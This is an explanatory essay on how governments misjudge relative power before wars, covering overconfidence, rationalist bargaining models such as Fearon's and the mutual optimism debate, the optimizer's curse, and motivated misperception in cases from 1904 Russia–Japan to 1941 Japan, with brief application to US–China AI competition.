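# Overconfidence and motivated misperception in judging relative power

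## What does it mean to misjudge relative power?

In international politics, relative power is how likely one side would be to win, or how much it could obtain, if it fought another over a dispute. Governments estimate it whenever they decide whether to threaten, concede or fight, and they often get it wrong, sometimes even with good information. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have studied these errors for decades, mostly by examining how wars began, and they disagree about the cause. Some attribute the errors to the psychology of leaders, and some to the way organisations handle intelligence. Others argue that two sensible governments can reach incompatible estimates. The United States and China now face a new form of the problem as each tries to judge how far ahead or behind it is in artificial intelligence (AI).

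Such an error is usually called a misperception, meaning a belief about the rival, oneself or the situation that differs from the facts or from what the evidence supported. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, uses the word broadly to include inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and wrong guesses about how others will react. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, separates errors about capabilities from errors about intentions, and applies both to adversaries and third states. Relative power is mostly a matter of capabilities, but it also depends on whether allies intend to join the fight, which can change who wins.

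### Counting forces and judging who would win

A government can count a rival's divisions, warships, factories or computer chips. The count may be wrong, but better intelligence brings it closer to the true figure. Relative power is a judgment based on that count and on much that no inventory includes. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on why wars happen, treats it as a single number, the probability that one side wins. That probability depends on the size and quality of the armed forces, the economies behind them, the quality of command, and circumstances that nobody can predict. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, adds strategy and tactics, the population's willingness to keep up a long war, and what third states intend to do.

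Two general staffs can agree on every figure and still disagree about the result. Fearon notes that military analysts in different countries may reach different conclusions about how a technology or doctrine will affect the course of a battle. Few people in 1940 expected the blitzkrieg to defeat France, and they were surprised more by how the German army used its tanks and aircraft than by how many it had. Jervis also thinks that the American entry largely decided the First World War. If he is right, even a perfect inventory of every European army in July 1914 would have left out the most important factor.

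Levy sees no need for a separate category of errors about one's own strength, because states assess an adversary's capabilities only by reference to their own. Overrating one's own army leads to the same mistake about who would win as underrating the rival's. But a military staff that overestimates both armies by a fifth may still judge their relative power correctly.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

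Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different things, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pull apart.

Overestimation is thinking that one is better than one is. For example, a student believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly when he got three, or a general staff expects to mobilise in ten days but needs twenty. Overplacement is thinking that one is better than others when one is not, as when a navy believes its gunners shoot better than a rival's but the two are equal. Only overplacement is by definition an error about relative standing, because a government that overestimates itself may be overestimating its rival just as much.

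Overprecision is being surer than one's accuracy warrants, and people can be too sure that they did badly as well as that they did well. Moore and Healy imagine 100 students who are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five out of ten, when 20 of them scored above five. As a group, these students are too sure of having done badly. A government can likewise be overprecise about its own weakness. It might give up a province without a fight because it feels certain that its chance of holding the province is close to 5%, when the evidence would support anything from 5% to 40%.

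Overestimation and overplacement do not reliably go together either. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the pattern reverses. Moore and Healy's explanation does not require vanity. Suppose a student expects to get five out of ten questions right, but the quiz is so hard that everybody gets two. Her impression of how she did is only a rough guide, so she sensibly settles on a score between that impression and her earlier expectation, say three. She knows even less about the others, so her guess for them stays closer to five, say four. She has overestimated her own score by a point and ranked herself below classmates who did equally well. On an easy quiz where everybody gets eight, the same reasoning gives seven for herself and six for the others, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself. This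 result may not carry over from quizzes to general staffs, but it is a good reason not to assume that "overconfident" means "expects to win".

Overconfidence is an error, and bias is one possible cause of it. An unmotivated bias comes from how people process information, regardless of what they want to be true. Jervis gives the example of observers who overrate a rival's hostility because they notice crises and new weapons, which are dramatic, more than cooperative acts, which mostly are not.

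A motivated bias is an error that serves a wish or a need, such as the need to believe that a chosen policy will work. Jervis suggests that leaders who see no hope in diplomacy and expect their military position to weaken may exaggerate their chance of winning a war now, because otherwise they would have to admit that their dilemma has no solution.

### The problem of proof

One can judge whether an estimate of relative power was a misperception by comparing it with what later turned out to be true, or by asking how reasonable the inference was given the information available at the time. These two standards often lead to different conclusions.

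Jervis distinguishes accurate judgment from good reasoning with a case about intentions, but the distinction applies equally to power. Shortly after Hitler took office, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. Military officials generally disagreed. Vansittart was right, and he credited his insight: "I knew the Germans better." But it is not clear that he reasoned better than his opponents or had more evidence.

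Outcomes are an even poorer guide when the judgment is a probability. Suppose a government puts its chance of victory at 70%, fights, and loses. Even if the estimate was correct, the government would lose three times in ten, so the defeat is only weak evidence of overconfidence. Defeat would be more likely if the true chance were 50%, but only by a ratio of five to three. No government fights ten comparable wars, but even if one did, gave itself a 70% chance in each, and won only five, we still could not be very sure it was overconfident. A true chance of 70% produces five or fewer wins in ten separate wars about 15% of the time.

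Even across many wars, the share that initiators lose can't show whether they misjudged their chances unless we also know what they estimated those chances to be. Levy cites a count by J. David Singer and Melvin Small in which the state that started the war lost it in 30 to 35% of interstate wars since 1816. One would expect the same rate if every initiator had put its chances of winning at 65 to 70% and been right. Some initiators thought their chances were lower. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army gave the country a fifty-fifty chance and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan fought anyway because its military position was deteriorating and victory would bring it more influence over its neighbours. Jervis draws the general lesson that a state may think its chances poor and still rationally choose war if conceding looks nearly as bad as losing.

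Those estimates are hard to recover. Leaders say things for effect, and some form a settled view only after they have acted, to fit what they did. In 1914 both Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, and Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, made well-known gloomy predictions, and it remains unclear whether these were their considered judgments. Jervis holds that only war can determine the true military balance against which such estimates would be compared, but even the outcome of a war doesn't show how likely each side was to win.

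It is fairer to judge a single decision by its reasoning than by its outcome, since outcomes become informative only over many cases. Defeat alone is weak support for the claim that a government misjudged its rival. The claim is strongest when documents show officials setting aside evidence they had.

### How a disagreement can rule out a settlement

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments in a dispute should usually be able to find terms that each prefers to fighting. Fearon expressed this in simple arithmetic, which also gives the point at which differing estimates of relative power rule out such terms.

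Let the stake be a territory of size 1, and let the winner of a war take all of it. Side A believes that it would win with probability pA, and that fighting would cost it the equivalent of a share cA of the territory. What A expects from war is pA × 1 + (1 − pA) × 0 − cA, which comes to pA − cA, and it will refuse any settlement that gives it less. Side B believes that A's chance is pB. B therefore expects 1 − pB − cB from war, and will let A have at most the remainder, pB + cB. A settlement exists only if the least that A demands is no greater than the most that B concedes:

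pA − cA ≤ pB + cB, or, rearranged, pA − pB ≤ cA + cB

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. It exists only if the amount by which the two sides together overestimate their chances of winning is no greater than their combined costs of war. If war costs each side 0.10, the range changes as follows.

| A's estimate of its own chance (pA) | B's estimate of A's chance (pB) | Least A demands | Most B concedes | Bargaining range |
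|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.85 |

When A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts it at 0.50, they disagree by 0.25, while their combined losses from a war would be only 0.20. A wants at least 0.65 of the territory and B will give up no more than 0.60, so no border satisfies both. A gives itself a 75% chance and B gives itself 50%, which adds up to 125%. This is mutual optimism, in which the two sides' expectations of success add up to more than 100%. If A's estimate were 0.60, the expectations would still add up to 110%, but a narrow range of deals would remain.

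Now suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.75, when it is really 0.50. Both are badly wrong, but a range still exists, from 0.65 to 0.85. B will get a worse settlement than it would if beliefs were accurate, since the range would then run from 0.40 to 0.60, but neither side needs to fight. The inequality does not include the true probability. Disagreement closes the range, and because A has only one true chance of winning, a disagreement means that at least one side is mistaken, though we cannot tell which from the arithmetic. If A's true chance is 0.75, B is the overconfident side in the first row.

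Pessimism on both sides, as in the last row, widens the range. In Slantchev's account, B offers a large concession because it fears that A is strong, and A gladly accepts because it thinks it is weaker than B believes.

The costs of war matter as much as the beliefs. If each side's cost doubles to 0.20, the disagreement in the first row no longer rules out a deal, because A demands 0.55 and B is ready to concede 0.70. Costs are measured relative to the stake, so a smaller stake has the same effect as a more destructive war. Levy makes a similar point against the historian Geoffrey Blainey's claim that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength, arguing that where the interests are small, the costs of war may be too high to justify the gains. The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the stake, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that a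 bargain once struck will hold. Even then, a bargaining range means only that acceptable terms exist, and the governments still have to find them.

Biases can push pA and pB apart, and so can private information, meaning facts about its own strength or resolve that only one side knows. New technology makes any such difference matter more. Slantchev works through a case in which A may be strong or weak and neither side knows which. Suppose a new weapon would raise A's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.90 if it works, and A thinks it 80% likely to work while B thinks it 20% likely. A then puts its chance of victory at 0.82 and B puts it at 0.58, a gap of 0.24, which is too wide for a deal at the costs in the table. If the weapon could raise A's chance only to 0.60, the same disagreement about whether it works would leave the estimates 0.06 apart, with plenty of room to settle.

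An AI gap, the difference between two countries in the AI they can build and use, makes relative power easy to misjudge because great powers have never tested such a gap in a contest with each other. Neither Washington nor Beijing has any record of how much advantage a lead of a given number of months provides. Officials in the two capitals could agree on the length of the lead and still disagree widely about who would win, because some might expect AI to decide the contest and others might expect it to change little.

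## Can two rational governments with good information both expect to win?

When two governments disagree about who would win a war, many scholars look for a psychological cause, and the historical record seems to support them. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, finds overconfidence in wars from ancient Greece to Ukraine. It cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who concluded that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740.

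Rationalists argue that when two governments both expect to win, this doesn't show that either reasoned badly. They call a government rational if it forms its beliefs from evidence by the rules of probability and then picks the option with the best expected result. Two such governments can both expect to win, but on the strictest account only if each knows something the other doesn't, and only until they learn that they disagree.

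### Private information and the reasons to keep it

Fearon considers three ways two governments might reach incompatible estimates. Leaders may believe nationalist talk about their soldiers' courage, analysts may differ in how well they handle a very complicated question, or one government may have private information about its forces, plans or allies. He accepts only private information as a fully rational cause. He treats analysts' differing ability to handle complexity as bounded rationality, meaning a limit on how well people can reason.

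His argument depends on the common-prior assumption, which holds that rational people with the same information assign the same probabilities. A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Under this assumption, if two rational people assign different probabilities, at least one of them must have seen evidence the other hasn't.

Suppose governments A and B both start by giving A's new missile a 50% chance of working. Each then gets a report on it from a separate source that is right 80% of the time. A's report is favourable and B's is unfavourable, so A raises its estimate to 80% and B lowers its to 20%. If each hears the other's estimate and trusts it, each can work out whether the other's report was favourable. The two reports are equally reliable and cancel out, so both governments return to 50%.

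The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people share a prior, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal. *Aumann-agreement is common*, an essay on the theorem, stresses the importance of trust, because a stated opinion is good evidence only if the speaker is honest.

Governments in a dispute have reasons to be dishonest. A weak state gains by claiming to be strong, and a strong one may want to hide how it plans to win. Fearon shows that if a government loses nothing by making an announcement, its rival should make the same demand whatever the announcement is, because a state that would back down has every reason to say the same as one that would fight. When the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, the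 German foreign secretary had already written, three days earlier, that there was certain to be "some blustering" in St Petersburg. To be believed, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and that can bring war closer.

Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan put its own chances at fifty-fifty, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and knew how much a decade of reform and training had done for its own largely untested army. It was willing to compromise, and might have got better terms by convincing the Russians of its strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply claimed to be strong, and explaining in detail how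 it planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning.

### What the other side's readiness to fight reveals

Governments that can't trust each other's words can still learn from each other's actions. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then decide simultaneously whether to bet on who has the higher number. If both agree, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie pays nothing, but each player also pays a small cost of less than one sixth. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything.

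Alice's prospects depend on which rolls would make Bob accept. Before she pays the cost, she can expect the following.

| Bob accepts with | Alice has a 4 | Alice has a 5 | Alice has a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any roll | +1/6 | +1/2 | +5/6 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | −2/3 | 0 | +2/3 |
| 6 only | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If Alice thinks only about her own die, she bets on a 4, a 5 or a 6. Bob does the same. But she can work out that he would accept the bet only with at least a 4. Against those rolls, her 4 loses on average and her 5 only breaks even, which is a loss once she has paid the cost of betting. She should therefore bet only with a 6. Bob reaches the same conclusion, so any bet between them would be a tie that costs them both money, and neither should ever bet, even with a 6.

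A crisis is like the dice game, with secret reports on the quality of each country's troops in place of the dice. A government with a good report might expect to beat an average opponent. But an opponent that is also ready to fight when it could settle probably has better troops than average.

Fey and Ramsay prove the result for any game in which both sides must stand firm for war to occur and either can obtain a settlement instead. Across all the situations in which war would break out, the two sides' average chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their average shares of a settlement. If both prefer war, each side's average chance of winning must exceed its average share by at least its cost of fighting, cA or cB. Adding the two conditions gives 1 ≥ 1 + cA + cB, which is false if war costs anything.

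The result also holds under some biases. Leaders in the model may ignore unwelcome news, or fail to draw any conclusion when an expected warning doesn't arrive. Mutual optimism still can't produce a war as long as they never rule out the true situation and the gaps in their knowledge follow a fairly orderly pattern. This is a problem for simple psychological accounts of war, in which disregarding bad news is one of the most commonly cited errors. But the result holds only where either side can insist on a settlement.

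### Can one side keep the peace by itself?

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar object that Fey and Ramsay assume a government can impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting. A government usually can't do this in a real crisis. In the model Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one side makes an offer and the other either accepts it or goes to war.

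Suppose again that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.10 of the disputed territory by fighting. A is either strong, with a 75% chance of winning, or weak, with a 25% chance, and only A knows which. A strong A will accept no less than 0.65 of the territory, while a weak A will accept 0.15. B can guarantee peace by offering 0.65, which leaves it with 0.35. If B offers 0.15 instead, it keeps 0.85 when A is weak, but gets a war worth only 0.15 to it when A is strong. The low offer is better for B on average as long as B puts the chance that A is strong below about 71%. If B puts it at 40%, the low offer is worth 0.57 on average, so B makes it. War then follows if A turns out to be strong, even though B weighed the risk correctly.

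Fey and Ramsay object that in models like this, B learns from A's refusal that it faces a strong opponent. B would then rather offer 0.65 than fight, but the rules of the game don't allow a new offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this objection depends on A having only two possible levels of strength. If A might also be moderately strong, B can reasonably stay hopeful after one refusal and make another offer that is too low. They also examine a game in which B may always reopen talks and A can never fight without B's consent. In that game, B has no reason to concede anything, and the existing border stays in place forever, even when both sides know that A would gain by going to war.

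Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, turned to models in which either side can start a war, and concluded that one side's optimism matters more in these models than optimism on both sides. The example above can show why. Suppose B now thinks there is a 70% chance that A is strong. B then puts A's overall chance of winning at 60% and would concede up to 0.70 rather than fight. A strong A demands only 0.65, so a bargaining range exists. But the low offer is still worth slightly more to B than the safe one (0.36 against 0.35), and a strong A will refuse it and fight.

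Slantchev and Tarar are right that an attack doesn't need the victim's consent, which makes their model the more realistic one. But in their model B takes a calculated risk that A is strong, and a government can do that without being confident of victory. The dice game is still a reason to think a government is irrational if it learns that its rival is ready to fight and doesn't revise its own estimate at all.

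### Starting from different beliefs

If the two governments don't share a prior, however, they can see the same evidence, know that they disagree, and go on disagreeing. In a model the political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built in 2004, war can break out because the two sides start with different beliefs about who is stronger. The fighting then provides evidence that brings those beliefs closer together.

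Even plenty of shared evidence may not remove such differences before anyone fights. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, show that people can continue to disagree if they are also unsure what the evidence means. Two general staffs that watch the same missile test may interpret it differently because they disagree about how closely tests resemble combat, and further tests won't necessarily settle that question.

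People can also agree about a group as a whole but disagree about its members. In *Rational Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Uhlig (2026) describe agents who correctly predict the overall distribution of results but disagree about who will do better than whom. By analogy, every government could know that about a third of attackers lose, and each could still believe that it would not be among them.

Models with different priors can account for almost any disagreement, but they don't explain where it came from. Fey and Ramsay prove that for every game between flawless reasoners with different priors, there is an equivalent game between flawed reasoners who share a prior, and vice versa, with the same actions being best in both. So nobody can tell from a government's choices alone whether it started from an unusual belief or handled its evidence badly, and whether to call it rational becomes partly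 a matter of definition.

### How choosing the best plan produces optimism

Choosing among plans can also make leaders too optimistic, even when no single estimate is biased. Suppose a leader has three plans for a war, each with a real 50% chance of success. The staff's estimate for each plan is independently and equally likely to be 40% or 60%, so on average it is correct. The leader adopts the plan with the highest estimate. All three estimates are 40% only one time in eight, so seven times in eight the chosen plan appears to have a 60% chance. On average, the leader expects a 57.5% chance of winning when the real chance is 50%.

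The gap grows with the number of plans and with the size of the errors.

| Number of plans, each with a true chance of 50% | Average estimate for the chosen plan, if estimates are 40% or 60% | The same, if estimates are 30% or 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 59.4% | 68.8% |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In the usual illustration, described on the online discussion site EA Forum, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of them scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 0.85 on average. In 2015, the political scientist Dan Altman applied the idea to war and called it the strategist's curse.

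A leader who understood the problem could correct for it. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends combining each estimate with prior beliefs, which pulls the high estimates down. Suppose a plan's true chance of success is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, and the staff's estimate is always ten points too high or too low. Only a 60% plan with an upward error can be rated at 70%, so the leader should read 70% as 60%. If he corrects every estimate this way, he won't be disappointed on average.

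Noisy estimates alone are therefore not enough for selection to cause overoptimism. Leaders may fail to make the correction. In the four studies reported in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if unaware of the problem and expected too much of the options they had chosen. Or leaders may make the correction but start from different priors. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen 2004) shows that rational people with different priors tend to pick actions whose chances they overestimate. They also tend to believe that they will outperform others, and to credit success to their own choices but blame failure on circumstances, all of which an observer could easily mistake for vanity.

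Selection also affects the historical record. A government that underestimates its chances of winning is more likely to stay at peace, so its error is less likely to appear in histories of war. Wishful thinking among leaders would explain Van Evera's finding about major wars, but false optimism would also be common before wars if leaders' estimates were unbiased but noisy.

### Sound reasoning and sober estimates

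In *How States Think* (2023), the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states are rational most of the time. They call a decision rational if it rests on a credible theory of how international politics works and results from genuine deliberation among policymakers. By this definition, a government can decide rationally and still lose because it lacked information. They count Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 and Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as rational, but not the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

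Such verdicts are contentious. Friedman and Zeckhauser list the two among scholars who think Lyndon Johnson was reasonable to fight in Vietnam, and note that others disagree. McDermott (2026) attacks the wider assumption of rational leadership in her work on nuclear deterrence. She suggests that an arrogant leader might not believe the other side could retaliate, and that a dying one might not care. The test also seems too easy to pass. Several credible theories are usually available, and a cabinet can settle on the one that promises victory and then deliberate at length. Proof that officials debated a war therefore doesn't show that they judged their relative power without bias.

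Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 shows how hard it is to separate optimism from desperation. The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* treats it as a case of optimism bias. Jervis agrees that Japan overestimated its chances, because its leaders wrongly thought the United States would be willing to fight a limited war and lose it. But he doesn't think they needed to expect victory to choose war. Avoiding war would have meant giving up their domination of China, which they equated with sacrificing the nation's survival. Correcting their misperception might therefore not have kept the peace. If a government values defeat at 0, victory at 100 and the required concession at only 10, war is the better choice whenever the chance of victory is above 10%.

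When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Japan had the more sober estimate of their relative strength. The tsar's advisers did not want a war, but they refused real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan was too weak to risk one. A historian who looked for overconfidence only in the attacker would miss Russia's. A state may also attack when both sides agree about their relative strength. If it is declining, it may fight because its rival cannot credibly promise restraint later, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

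### Telling bias from private information

If private information causes a disagreement, it should disappear once both sides see the same facts and trust them. In laboratory experiments, people given identical facts often still disagree, but no one can run that experiment on rival governments. Researchers can instead study secrets that later came to light. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub did this with secret alliances, which make a state stronger than its opponent realises. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they concluded that mutual optimism arising from such secrets is a plausible trigger for conflict.

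Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true, is another way to distinguish overconfidence from a lack of information. A rational official who lacks information can still be well calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that national security officials were overwhelmingly overconfident in more than 60,000 judgments, and a lack of information can't explain that result. However, the officials were answering a large set of questions, not deciding in a cabinet whether to go to war.

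Separating selection from wishful thinking would require estimates that officials wrote down before choosing a plan, including estimates for the plans they rejected. If selection explains the overconfidence, the estimates should be about right on average, but the one for the chosen plan should already be too high before the decision. If officials are justifying a choice, their estimate for the chosen plan should rise after they commit to it.

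A single war will rarely show whether leaders misjudged relative power because of bias or because they lacked information. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that uncertainty is necessary for war but doesn't determine which crises end in one, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Still, the evidence in some cases favors one explanation. Fearon notes that most European observers in 1904 shared Russia's low opinion of the Japanese army, although they had no comparable need to believe in a Russian victory. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, knew its capabilities better. Both facts suggest that the Russians lacked information, though most Europeans may also have shared a prejudice. The case for bias would be much stronger if Russian files showed that officials had received accurate reports on the Japanese army and dismissed them.

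## How do expectations and wishes bend the reading of the same evidence?

An official who dismisses an accurate report on a rival's army may do so because it contradicts what he expects or what he wants. Jervis at first thought that expectations explained most errors of this kind, and later gave wishes a larger role. The official's memo may look much the same either way, so old files rarely show which was the cause. Bargaining experiments have come closer to separating the two, because researchers could give two people the same documents and randomly assign the side each would defend.

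### How a belief survives contrary evidence

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers fit new information to the theories they already hold, and that these theories influence even what they notice. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people a series of playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the odd cards than the normal ones, and at first they sometimes mistook an odd card for a normal one. Once they had identified one odd card correctly, they recognised others much faster.

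Intelligence analysts can miss evidence in the same way. In 1962 several ships with especially large hatches sailed to Cuba riding high in the water. Their cargo had to be bulky but light, and strategic missiles were almost the only cargo that matched that description. Jervis thinks only someone trying to show that the Soviet Union would take great risks was likely to notice this.

The evidence people do notice is usually ambiguous. To someone using one eye, a golf ball close by and a basketball further off can look the same. Evidence about other states is often ambiguous in this way, and some of it is deliberately deceptive. The more ambiguous the evidence, and the more confident people are in their theory, the more the theory shapes how they interpret it. Jervis was writing about intentions, but the point applies to strength too. If an army halts halfway through an exercise, an observer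 who thinks it weak may see a breakdown in supply, while one who thinks it strong may see a planned test of its reserves.

People also settle on an interpretation too soon. Bruner and Postman found that people tended to settle on a guess about a card after very little confirmation, and then almost nothing could change their answer. They had no practical reason to decide early, unlike governments, which often have to act before all the evidence is in.

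Once someone has formed a view, contrary facts tend to arrive one at a time, each small enough to explain away. Suppose an analyst who is 90% sure that a rival's army is weak receives five independent reports, each twice as likely if the army is strong as if it is weak. Together they should cut his confidence to 22%. But one report alone should lower it only to 82%, so he may decide that this is too little to change his assessment and return to 90% before the next report comes. If he does this each time, he is as sure after five reports as he was at the start. Jervis expects people to revise their views more when contrary information arrives all at once, because the conflict is then harder to overlook.

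The analyst may even become more confident. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (Winter 1982–83), adds that people don't realise how much their beliefs shape what they see. They think events are confirming their view, when someone who started from a different view would read the same events differently. Suppose the halted exercise is equally likely whether the army is weak or strong. The analyst should then stay at 90%. If he instead counts it as twice as likely from a weak army, he moves to 95%.

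### When it is reasonable to explain evidence away

Jervis thought some of this was rational. No theory fits every fact, and an analyst who gave up his view at each odd report would never hold one for long. Scientists behave in much the same way. Michael Polanyi wrote that results in his laboratory contradicted the laws of nature every hour, and that he put this down to experimental error, knowing that he might one day miss a great discovery. The astronomer Lalande missed one in 1795. He found that a star had apparently shifted, thought this unreasonable, crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. If he had followed them up, he could have discovered Neptune. But most such discrepancies really are mistakes. Governments have another reason to doubt odd reports, because a rival may be trying to deceive them.

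People can reach the right conclusion without being open-minded. According to Jervis, Winston Churchill fitted ambiguous evidence to his own view of Hitler, just as Neville Chamberlain did. Churchill did not check whether the appeasers could explain each Nazi action better than he could. At the time of a decision, the view that later proves wrong may have at least as much evidence behind it as the correct one.

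Jervis couldn't say exactly where reasonable persistence turns into error, though he thought people hold on to established views too long more often than they abandon them too easily. Probability theory gives a more definite standard. An analyst may give each doubtful report little weight, but he has to add up those weights. He also can't count an event as support for a belief if he needed that belief to interpret the event. Historians can sometimes check the written record for both mistakes, since an assessment may ignore the accumulated reports or cite the same assumption several times as if it were new evidence.

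### Do leaders believe what they want to believe?

In 1968 Jervis suspected that people overrated wishful thinking as a cause of error. Psychologists had found that many apparent effects of desire were really effects of expectation, and he thought the same could be true in politics. For example, the United States misjudged the political climate in Cuba when it backed the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. American officials believed that communist governments were unpopular, and that belief alone could have misled them, even though the error looks like wishful thinking.

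The effects of hope and expectation are easier to tell apart when the two point in opposite directions. Jervis thought that expectation usually had the stronger effect in those cases. Washington would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but it read ambiguous signs as evidence that North Vietnam was not. His 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, was similarly cautious about the influence of wishful thinking.

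By the early 1980s he had partly changed his mind, and said so in a footnote to *Deterrence and Perception*. His main example there is the British fear, throughout the 1930s, that German bombers would destroy London at the start of a war. The British overestimated the damage from each ton of bombs by a factor of 25. Almost all their analyses extrapolated from a few raids on London during the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study, although much of British policy depended on these estimates. They also believed that Hitler was willing and able to make their cities his main target, but the German air force existed mainly to support ground troops.

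Jervis doubts that memories of the earlier raids were the main reason the British overestimated German air power, because the error was useful to almost everyone. The Royal Air Force justified its existence as a separate service by the power of strategic bombing. If it had recognised that the German air force mainly supported an army, people might have asked why the British one didn't do the same. Supporters of appeasement could cite the German bombers as a reason for conciliation, and opponents could cite them as a reason to rearm. Wishes and needs can therefore make a government too pessimistic about its relative power as well as too optimistic.

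Desperation is the more familiar motive, and it usually produces optimism. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied three governments that pressed ahead with a challenge and were surprised by the response: India before its border war with China in 1962, the United States as it advanced into North Korea in 1950, and the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis. In Jervis's summary, each was so preoccupied with what it would lose by holding back that it couldn't see how painful its adversary's response would be. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance, a refusal to perceive or understand something very threatening.

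Lebow and Janice Gross Stein developed the argument with Jervis in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). They held that leaders often challenge a rival because they feel vulnerable at home or abroad, rather than because they see an opportunity. Lebow's chapter on the Falklands war describes an Argentine junta that needed a success and convinced itself that Britain would not fight to recover the islands. Stein's work on Egypt shows that pressure doesn't always distort judgment. Anwar Sadat felt he had to act in 1973, but Egypt planned a limited war because it knew how strong Israel was.

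A leader's estimate of his chances can depend on how bad the alternatives look. In 1988, Jervis described how leaders who expect diplomacy to achieve little and their military position to weaken overrate their chance of winning now. Their two pessimistic beliefs may produce the optimistic one, even though the three are logically independent. A poor diplomatic outlook, for example, is not evidence about the strength of the enemy's army.

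Suppose a leader values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and the best available settlement at 35, and his staff puts the chance of victory at 30%. War is worth 30 to him, so he should settle, however much he dislikes the terms. If that dislike leads him to believe the chance is 50%, he will fight. In rationalist models, the probability of winning and the value of a settlement are separate, so a rival can make a tougher demand without changing the probability. If Jervis is right, the tougher demand may itself make the other side more confident of winning.

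Jervis's best-known possible example of motivated misperception is Japan in 1941. He suspects that its leaders believed the United States would fight only a limited war at least partly because they found the American demands intolerable and saw no escape unless that belief was true. He cites the political scientist Robert Scalapino, who found that contingency planning had taken on a desperate quality and that officials had pushed aside the question "Can we win?" Scalapino's findings are better evidence of motivated misperception than Japan's defeat is, because they concern how the leaders reasoned. But the leaders may also have expected a limited war because Japan had won one against a larger power in 1904–05.

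### The same case file, read from two sides

Partisans can disagree even about what happened in front of them. In a 1954 study, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did. But these students had chosen their universities, and may already have had different beliefs about which team played fair. Researchers have to assign people to sides themselves to isolate the effect of taking a side.

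*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer, reports an experiment on how people read the same evidence. Autor describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, a motorcyclist's $100,000 suit against a car driver. Each knew that the other had the same file and that a judge had read it and decided on an award. Before negotiating, each guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement.

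The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both submitted a bid, and if the bids overlapped they settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again, up to $25,000 each. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money.

Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file. The others read it and made their guesses first, then learned their side just before the negotiation. Those who knew their side from the start failed to settle more often. Earlier experiments had already found that pairs with more biased predictions settled less often, but this might have been because stubborn people both made biased predictions and bargained badly. Varying when people learned their side rules out this explanation. Autor notes that the timing no longer seems to matter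 after controlling for differences between the two sides' perceptions, which suggests that it affected settlement by changing what people believed.

The researchers expected this result because they thought it was easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. If they were right, the tendency to stick with a first interpretation, which causes problems in Jervis's account, protected people who read the file before they had a stake in it from bias.

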